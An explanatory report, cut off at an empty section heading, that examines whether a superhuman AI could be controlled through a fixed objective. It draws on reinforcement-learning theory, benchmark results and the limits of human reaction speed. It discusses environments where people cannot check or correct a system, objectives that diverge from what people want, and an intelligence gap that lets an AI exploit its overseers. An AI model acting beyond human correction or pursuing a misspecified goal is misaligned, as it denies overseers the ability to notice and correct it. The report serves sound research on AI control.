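# Whether superhuman general AI can be controlled through fixed objectives

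## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than only one task such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for a system at roughly the level of a median human. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually every task in human affairs. If people build a superintelligence, they will want to keep it under control, and one obvious way is to write down its objective very carefully and then never change it. The question is whether that would be enough, given that the machine might work in places, or at speeds, where nobody can follow what it is doing.

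People already do something similar with one another. Someone with savings who knows little about markets hires a fund manager and gives her a single instruction, to make the money grow as fast as she can. He cannot follow her trades or tell a reckless one from a prudent one. He sees only a figure on a quarterly statement. If he forgot to mention that he needs the money in two years, the statements may look excellent until he needs it. Two things still protect him. The manager shares most of his ideas about what money is for, and auditors and regulators can follow her work. Neither protection is automatic with a superhuman machine.

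### Agents, environments and rewards

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions at each step. Its *environment* is whatever turns those actions into its next observations and rewards. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far.

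Legg and Hutter (2007) give a small example in *Universal Intelligence*. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses how many will land heads. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that supplies the coins, tosses them and pays out. The guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. The reward is both coins, worth a dollar, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. "Always guess one" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. A player who keeps count of the results can do better if the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64% of the time, so the player should switch to guessing two.

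The *objective* is the standard by which someone scores the agent's behaviour or its results, and it is separate from the reward. Suppose the organiser runs the coin game to find out who reasons well about chance. Good reasoning about chance is the objective, and the dollar is only his way of measuring it. A player who guesses at random and gets lucky collects the dollars without meeting the objective.

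Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on this model. They wanted one that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chess computers alike, and they started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That left them with the problem of how the agent finds out what its goal is. Building the goal in would tie each agent to a single one, and explaining it in words assumes an agent that understands language. So they let the reward carry it, much as a trainer does with a dog. The agent's only standing aim is to collect reward, and what earns reward depends on the environment. Their score for an agent $\pi$ is

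$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which is formally the same as its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. $\mu$ is one environment, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the total finite without a separate rule for discounting future rewards. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance.

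$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of just under a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because $E$ is infinite and a probability cannot be spread evenly over it. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data should be preferred. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

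Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. $\Upsilon$ is a definition, and a practical test could only estimate it by trying the agent on a sample of environments.

The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in the one environment where the task is chess and very little elsewhere, so it scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Generality on this account means coverage of environments, so anyone who calls a system general should say which ones it covers. The common alternative defines AGI by human-level performance over a broad range of tasks, which Bennett (2025) finds intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify.

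The set of environments can also be smaller than $E$. Genewein and colleagues, who include both inventors of the score, still use it as a loose guide nearly twenty years later. They note that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could narrow the set to tasks of current and future human interest, either by removing the other tasks or by giving them less weight. A similar restriction gives the two kinds of environment that matter for the argument. In a *human-operable environment*, people can learn to act competently with the tools they have. In a *machine-only environment*, some machine can act competently but people cannot, even with their tools. An agent's score over all of $E$ is a single total, so it doesn't show how much of the reward came from each kind.

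### What "fixed" can mean

There are three things people might mean when they call an objective fixed, and they do not have to go together.

"Fixed" might mean that nobody ever revises the objective. In the fund manager example, the client gives his instruction on the first day and says nothing more, whatever she does with the money.

"Fixed" might mean that the objective stops changing when training ends. Developers adjust a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, during training and usually stop afterwards. Any goals the model acquired in training then stay the same, even if its operators give it new instructions every day. The Legg-Hutter score is awkward to apply to such a model because the agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, is a learning algorithm that keeps learning for as long as it runs. Genewein and colleagues therefore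 say that AIXI's proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training procedure. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

A "fixed objective" can also mean one that the system treats as certain, giving no weight to the possibility that the people who wrote it got it wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell criticizes machines of this sort in *Human Compatible*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the book's warning that they will pursue their objective "no matter how wrong it is".

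It is easy to have one of these without another. Developers might permanently settle on the objective "find out what your users want and help them to get it", and the system would still be uncertain about what that objective requires. Legg and Hutter remark of their own agent that "in a sense its goal is fixed", because it always maximises reward, although it must discover what earns reward. In the argument below, a *fixed objective* is one that people settle in advance and do not revise in response to what the system later does or learns. The system's parameters need not be frozen, and it need not treat the objective as certain.

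### Control, alignment and containment

*Control* is people's ability to set a system's goals, notice when it departs from them and correct it in time. Noticing matters as much as the power to act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia. The patient's muscles are sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no signal from them about the position of his body. Wiener was equally concerned with timing. However good the brake is, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before he touches it.

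*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly than this, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. They distinguish it from influence with the example of a farmer who cannot cook, who has influence over his fields but stays hungry after a great harvest. By their definition, humanity could remain in control of its food supply, for example, without being able to direct any particular AI. The argument about fixed objectives concerns control of the AI itself, but much of the process they describe still applies, namely a continual loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise (cyberneticians call this requisite variety).

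Chin and colleagues hold that whoever is in control must be able to keep re-setting the goals. That requirement does not carry over here, because it would rule out control through a fixed objective by definition. "Correcting" a system therefore has a weaker meaning here: bringing it back to its objective, or stopping it, without changing the objective. In the same way, a client can dismiss a manager who ignores an instruction without changing the instruction.

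Alignment and containment are often confused with control. A system is *aligned* if its goals match what people want, and *contained* if it cannot get out of the computers and networks where people have put it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, separates alignment from control but counts containment as part of the control problem, which it describes as whether humans could "contain or deactivate" a system more capable than themselves. This report also separates containment from control, because a contained system may still pursue a goal that nobody chose and nobody can change. An aligned system might behave well even though nobody could redirect it if it stopped doing so. People could also control a system whose goals take no account of their welfare, provided that they noticed and corrected each departure from what they wanted.

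### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system learns well in every human-operable environment.
2. There are machine-only environments, in which machines can act competently and people cannot.
3. The system would act in some of them.
4. A fixed objective that humans wrote does not reliably settle what good behaviour is in those environments.
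5. Humans cannot check or correct the system's behaviour there.

Therefore a fixed objective does not give people control of the system.

This argument is reconstructed from several writers, and no one of them should be credited with all of it. Wiener comes closest. He was writing when the best learning machines played checkers, and he reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. To that extent, it had escaped its maker's control. He also saw how a badly chosen objective can cause harm. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules for victory do not match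 what the country wants.

The idea of machine-only environments draws on comparisons between brains and computers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists constraints on the human brain, including cell count, energy, signalling speed, memory and input/output bandwidth, and notes that some or all of them would not apply to some possible artificial systems. Genewein and colleagues point out that present language models take in several books in seconds, that more computing power speeds up their internal processing, and that their operators can copy them exactly, including their memory. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, so "human-level" and "general" are different things. The second premise makes the further claim that some environments are closed to people, which these advantages alone do not establish.

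Other writers reach similar conclusions through different arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to four speakers the view that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable: a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit lesser ones, so humans could not control it or contest its decisions. That argument depends on a contest between humans and AI, whereas the five premises would hold just as well for a system that bears nobody ill will and does exactly what its objective specifies. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defends a much broader claim, that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and reproduces the objection that such a claim has to cover every approach anyone will ever think of. The conclusion above concerns only fixed objectives, and leaves open whether people could keep control by revising the objective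 as they go or by some means other than an objective.

The premise that the system learns well wherever people can operate is meant to make it credible that the system would go on to act where people cannot, but it has no direct bearing on control. This inference, from competence in all human-operable environments to action in machine-only ones, is the *extension step*. The last two premises concern control itself. If people can neither check nor correct the system, they have already lost control of it as defined above, whatever its objective. The premise about the objective is included to answer the obvious objection that nobody would need to check a system whose objective was good enough. Wiener connected the two premises when he wrote that if we start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the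 one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

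## What it means to learn well in every environment humans can operate in

Learning well wherever people can operate could mean any of four things. A system might collect a lot of reward on average, which the Legg-Hutter score measures. It might eventually behave as well as any system could. It might learn as quickly as a person, or it might eventually perform at least as well as a person, however long that takes.

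Suppose a firm sends driverless vans to a hundred towns. In each town, a new human driver makes 10 deliveries an hour after a month and 15 after a year, and nobody could make more than 20. The firm's most expensive van makes 18 an hour in ninety-nine of the towns and none in the hundredth, where it cannot read the street signs. Its average of 17.8 is better than an experienced driver's, but it has not learned to deliver in the hundredth town. A mid-range van keeps pace with new drivers for a month and then stops improving, so it learns as quickly as a person at first but ends up worse. A cheap van takes ten years to reach 15 deliveries an hour, so it ends up as good as a person but learns much more slowly. A faulty van drives into a river on its first morning. Nothing it does after that can earn any reward, so from then on it is behaving as well as anything could in its position.

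The premise covers every environment humans can operate in, so high average performance isn't enough, because an AI could achieve it and still fail completely in one environment. The most ambitious of the four standards is to behave as well as anything could, and this standard has a precise mathematical theory.

### Agents that end up optimal

The theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It starts with the weights that the Legg-Hutter score gives these environments. After each step, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it just observed. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the new weights. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out this calculation.

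Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average, in every computable environment. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI can stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified example, which works like a machine with two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that. The agent starts by giving "never" a probability of one half and "from the very beginning" a probability of one quarter, and each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying B at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it presses B at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that B will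 ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and trying again has a lower expected value than staying with A. If B would have started giving rewards at step 5,000, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on, because although it still learns from what it observes, it no longer observes anything about B.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could do better. They compared the agent with the best that anything could still achieve from the agent's present position. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest achievable value in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of the agent's policy $\pi$ from the same point. "Value" here means the total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall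 disappears in every environment in the class:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]=0$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the shortfall disappears on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]=0$$

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks toward zero. Both definitions count the van in the river as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regret this, but they think it is unavoidable for learners in environments with states they can't escape.

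Their results are mostly negative. They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal across all deterministic computable environments, whatever computable method of discounting is used. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never sees a difference between the two environments, so it keeps choosing "up" and misses the larger reward. Randomised policies can avoid this problem. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that randomises its exploration and is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

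Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. If a program can compute the agent's next action, someone can write an environment that runs this program and rewards only a different action. The agent then receives 0 at every step, when another action would have given it 1. This environment has to be about as complex as the agent because it contains a copy of the agent. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the world does not generally seem to be so adversarial, though another learning machine might be. They doubt that a program with a supply of random numbers could be weakly optimal, but they leave the question open.

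Whether an agent can be weakly optimal, even if it is uncomputable, depends on how far ahead it looks. Under geometric discounting it looks equally far ahead at every age, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for this case, which explores in random bursts that become longer but rarer. Under another discounting rule, step $k$ has a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step 1,000, half the weight of its future lies beyond step 2,000, so a prize is worth pursuing even if it takes 1,000 seemingly wasted steps to unlock. At step 1,000,000, a prize that takes a million such steps is worth pursuing too. The agent would waste too much of its life if it kept checking for such prizes, but might miss one if it stopped, so no weakly optimal policy exists for this rule, computable or not.

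### Why learning everything means trying everything

An asymptotically optimal agent would probably not last long. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes *ergodic* environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and made two others. The first is that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance. The second, which they call "No Heaven", is that in the agent's actual environment, no course of action brings its value ever closer to the maximum. The agent may receive a perfect reward from time to time, even infinitely often, but it cannot receive near-perfect rewards forever.

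These assumptions first imply that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action 50 times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine another computable environment that is identical to the real one except that the 51st try leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent's history would be the same in both, because it never makes the 51st try. Its rewards would stay well short of the maximum available in the imagined environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there, as the assumptions require. It must therefore make the 51st try, and by the same reasoning the 52nd, and so on without end. The full lemma covers every computable course of action of any finite length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

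Suppose that one of these recurring situations always offers some course of action with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. The agent will take that course again and again. Its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-1/1000)^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. Unless such opportunities stop arising, the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it no longer has any way to bring about its own destruction. They concede that the word would be silly for a chess program, but a person in the same position has lost many ordinary abilities. They note that even a pen counts as a danger in a mental hospital.

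For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, because the dangerous opportunities might only become rare. The theorem holds for any event that the agent's history would reveal, not just the agent's own destruction, so an asymptotically optimal agent in charge of a dam will eventually either burst it or lose the ability to. The three known asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues single out as the most interesting all try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

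One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look sensible, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

People become competent without doing any of this. A learner driver often sits beside an instructor who has a second brake pedal, parents keep small children away from ponds, and most people who know which mushrooms are poisonous learned it from someone else. People are heavily protected while they learn, and there is much they never try. The premise cannot reasonably require more of a machine, so it should not require optimal behaviour in the limit. A fairer version would be that the system, given the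 kind of instruction and protection people get, becomes at least as competent as people who have learned to operate in that environment, without needing much more experience than they did. None of the theorems above rules this out, because they concern learners that must cope with every computable environment, and the environments in which people can operate are a small part of that class. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions.

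### Whether people are general learners

Even the fairer version of the premise treats human competence as the measure of generality, which several researchers object to. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If a surgeon cut the million or so nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain and reconnected them in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The scrambled signal would carry just as much information, but the brain expects neighbouring fibres to carry signals from neighbouring points.

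If Yampolskiy is right, a system that satisfied the premise and could do nothing else would be human-level AI but not AGI. His definition would also change the argument about control. A general system would by definition be able to learn in machine-only environments, so there would be no need to infer this from its competence in human ones. Restating the premise as "the system is an AGI" in his sense would therefore assume part of what the argument has to show.

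LeCun and three other researchers attack the idea at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see which abilities they lack. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is not good at chess, because an easily written program beats him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have very little of any of these, and so can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

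Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, since the premise is about existing people with the tools they have. But chess is still an environment humans can operate in, even though machines beat Carlsen, because people can learn to play it competently.

Their other claim, which would change the premise more, is that an AI that does both protein folding and laundry folding is very unlikely to be as good at either as a specialist. This is partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what any all-purpose method can achieve. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They expect it to come from many specialised parts, so "the system" that learns well everywhere might be a collection of specialists rather than a single agent.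 No individual person is a competent surgeon, pilot, plumber and violinist, so the premise requires a single machine to do more than any one person has.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence forms a single scale. They start from a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but see no principled way to weigh the many kinds of goals and environments against one another. People do badly in most environments, including the deep sea and the middle of the sky. AI systems will probably have a "strange" profile, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and will make mistakes that hardly any person would.

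If they are right, the premise may never come true. A system might outperform people in almost every environment but do very badly in a few, and so fail a test that allows no exceptions. This would do little to reassure anyone worried about control, because such a system could still act in machine-only environments.

### How near current systems are

Definitions of AGI differ in much the same way as the standards for "learning well". Among those that Goldfeder and colleagues collect, one requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which allows for some gaps. Both concern how well the system performs, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing this would require an ever-growing list of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of AI, instead defines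 AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition concerns how quickly the system learns, which the Foundation has built a benchmark to measure.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, which consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so it has to work out what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols and draw only on ideas that everyone is assumed to have, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The world changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions do not help. The Foundation has made 25 of the games public, uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

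The score depends on how many actions the player needs the first time it plays a game. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If people need $h$ actions for a level and a model needs $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ on that level, with a cap on how much it can gain by using fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

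The human baseline comes from members of the public whom the Foundation did not select for any special skill. According to *VISTA* (2026), which presents a system for playing such games, 486 people took part, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. Humans are often said to solve 100% of the games, but this means only that each game met that standard, not that any one person could solve them all. For each level, $h$ is roughly the median for the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

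When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost saturated it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its best result, 99.9%, came with the Provider Adapter at a lower reasoning setting. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain from the same two features in an earlier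 model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. For a comparison with people, there is a good case for using the higher figure, because human players remember their own reasoning between moves. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. By this measure it learned faster than people, but at a higher cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid its human participants about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

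*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) later tested an agent called SARBLOH on the public games. In one run it cleared 143 of 183 levels, and on a typical cleared level it needed about three-quarters as many actions as people. This fits ARC Prize's earlier observation that recent models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. However, the result is weak evidence of progress, because the public games are easier than the private ones and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

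Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

A benchmark also tests only a sample of environments. A model that solved all 55 games drawn at random from a larger pool could still fail about one in twenty of the games in that pool, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result would give no such assurance about environments outside the pool, which include most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize looked for games that an untrained person could finish in about 20 minutes, whereas learning to run a farm or bring up a child takes years. Even within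 the benchmark, success on some games may not carry over to others. With a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests, on which language models can already beat the average person without having anything like a person's range of abilities.

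The games are also safe. A wrong move uses up some of the player's actions, and sometimes there is a key to undo it. Astra's score is therefore evidence about how quickly it learns where mistakes do little harm. It does not show whether Astra could learn to fly an aeroplane or run a chemical plant without destroying anything, and humans can operate in those environments too.

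## Environments that humans cannot operate in

The second premise requires environments in which people cannot become competent, even with their tools. Chess doesn't qualify, because people can become competent at it even though machines beat the best players. In *Superintelligent*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives noughts and crosses as an example of a game in which even a superintelligence playing perfectly could not beat a careful person.

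The meaning of "even with their tools" depends on what counts as a tool. If a machine that makes its own decisions counts, people can operate wherever their machines can, and the premise is false by definition. Something should therefore count as a tool only if people still choose the actions. Microscopes and cranes qualify, but an autopilot doesn't, even if a person chose the destination.

### What shuts people out

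An environment can be impossible for people to operate in because events happen too fast, too much data comes in, there is too much to hold in mind at once, there are too many actions to coordinate, or people have no suitable sense or limb. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could surpass people in much the same ways, running hundreds of times faster, parsing far more data, holding far more in mind and forming larger and more effective groups.

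Of the barriers to humans operating in an environment, speed is the easiest to measure. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues report that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about a second to notice such a cue and physically respond. They take longer when the cue is surprising. In the experiments behind *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), reaction times rose by 32 milliseconds for each extra bit of information in what people saw. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Johnson and colleagues also mention a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. It could prepare almost 880,000 trades, one after another, in the time the grandmaster takes to notice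 the checkmate.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares the hardware of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. These ratios exaggerate the difference in thinking speed, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a single processor cycle accomplishes very little. A better guide is how long people and machines take to do the same task.

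*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, of which a person's behaviour uses about 10. A fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. The rate is similar in tasks that don't depend on finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement, which holds 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Other activities in the paper range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

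*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280 books. A language model that took five seconds per book would read that many in about ten hours.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits a second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. A tennis player's body handles far more than 10 bits a second. But people in an unfamiliar environment have to think about what they are doing, at least until practice makes it automatic, so the low figure still matters there.

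Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small too. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. Experts get around this limit by packing more into each item. A chess player, for example, can remember a familiar group of pieces as one item. Some language models can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, although they do not use all of them equally well.

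Long-term storage is less of a problem for people. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* reports an upper bound on the brain's storage of roughly 60 terabytes, based on about $10^{14}$ synapses at 5 bits each. Someone who took in 10 bits every waking second for 80 years would collect about 2 gigabytes. If these figures are anywhere near right, people fill only a small fraction of their memory in a lifetime.

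People act as slowly as they take in information. Zheng and Meister estimate that even a professional player of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, acts at only about 10 bits a second, and they consider it unexplained why people can do only one thing at a time. A controller for a fusion experiment, described below, sets 19 voltages 10,000 times a second, and the voltages have to work together. More people can help when a task can be divided, as in running an airport, but 19 people controlling one voltage each could not consult one another in a ten-thousandth of a second.

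The remaining barrier is that humans may lack the senses or limbs an environment requires. Ali Minai, in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), argues that what an agent can do in an environment, which psychologists call its "affordances", depends on how the environment fits the agent's sensors and means of action. For example, a person can't use a computer network without an interface such as a screen and keyboard. Minai notes that tools can add affordances, so this barrier is often the easiest to remove.

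Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which would overcome different barriers. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would have nearly three hours of thinking time each second, so it could act where events are too fast for people, and it could read more. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. It can divide data among those minds and coordinate many actions, but it gains little when a single decision must be made too quickly to split up. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It might hold more in mind at once, or see patterns that a person would miss no matter how long they looked. All three would still need hardware to provide any missing senses or limbs.

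It is uncertain how many environments extra intelligence would open. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than they have since, without any comparable gain in power, so a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Existing machines are firmer evidence for the second premise than such comparisons.

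### Trading in less than a second

Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond, for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up, and falling by more than 0.8% in total. They defined a spike as the same pattern in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 events that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or more than ten per trading day. One crash and one spike they show in detail each lasted 25 milliseconds.

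The shorter events were more common and followed a different pattern. The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a regular relation between how large a price movement is and how rare it is, which also holds for prices over longer periods. The fit broke down as Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. People need about that long to react, so the researchers concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below these durations. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the version published the next year, describes this as a new regime in which humans lose the ability to intervene in real time.

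They attribute the crashes to crowding. In their model, $N$ traders choose among $2^{m+1}$ strategies that react to the last $m$ price movements. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple and can use little history, so $m$ is small and the traders outnumber the strategies. Many of them then buy or sell at the same moment without meaning to act together. The typical price swing grows in proportion to $N$ under these conditions, but roughly with $\sqrt{N}$ when strategies are plentiful. A hundred times as many traders would make the swings a hundred times as large in a crowded market and only about ten times as large in an uncrowded one.

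The evidence that people were absent is indirect, because Johnson and colleagues did not know who had made each trade. They accept that such data might be needed to choose between their explanation and others. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with, plays a dominant role in such events on the US market, so crowding may not be the whole explanation. It is much harder to dispute that nobody could have stepped in, because a 25-millisecond crash is over before anyone can notice it.

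People wrote these trading programs and set their objectives, and a firm can switch its program off after a minute of bad trading. But nobody intended the crashes, which arose from many programs trading for different owners. As Johnson and colleagues point out, markets have no real-time controller, so people have to rely on rules chosen beforehand.

### Holding a plasma in place

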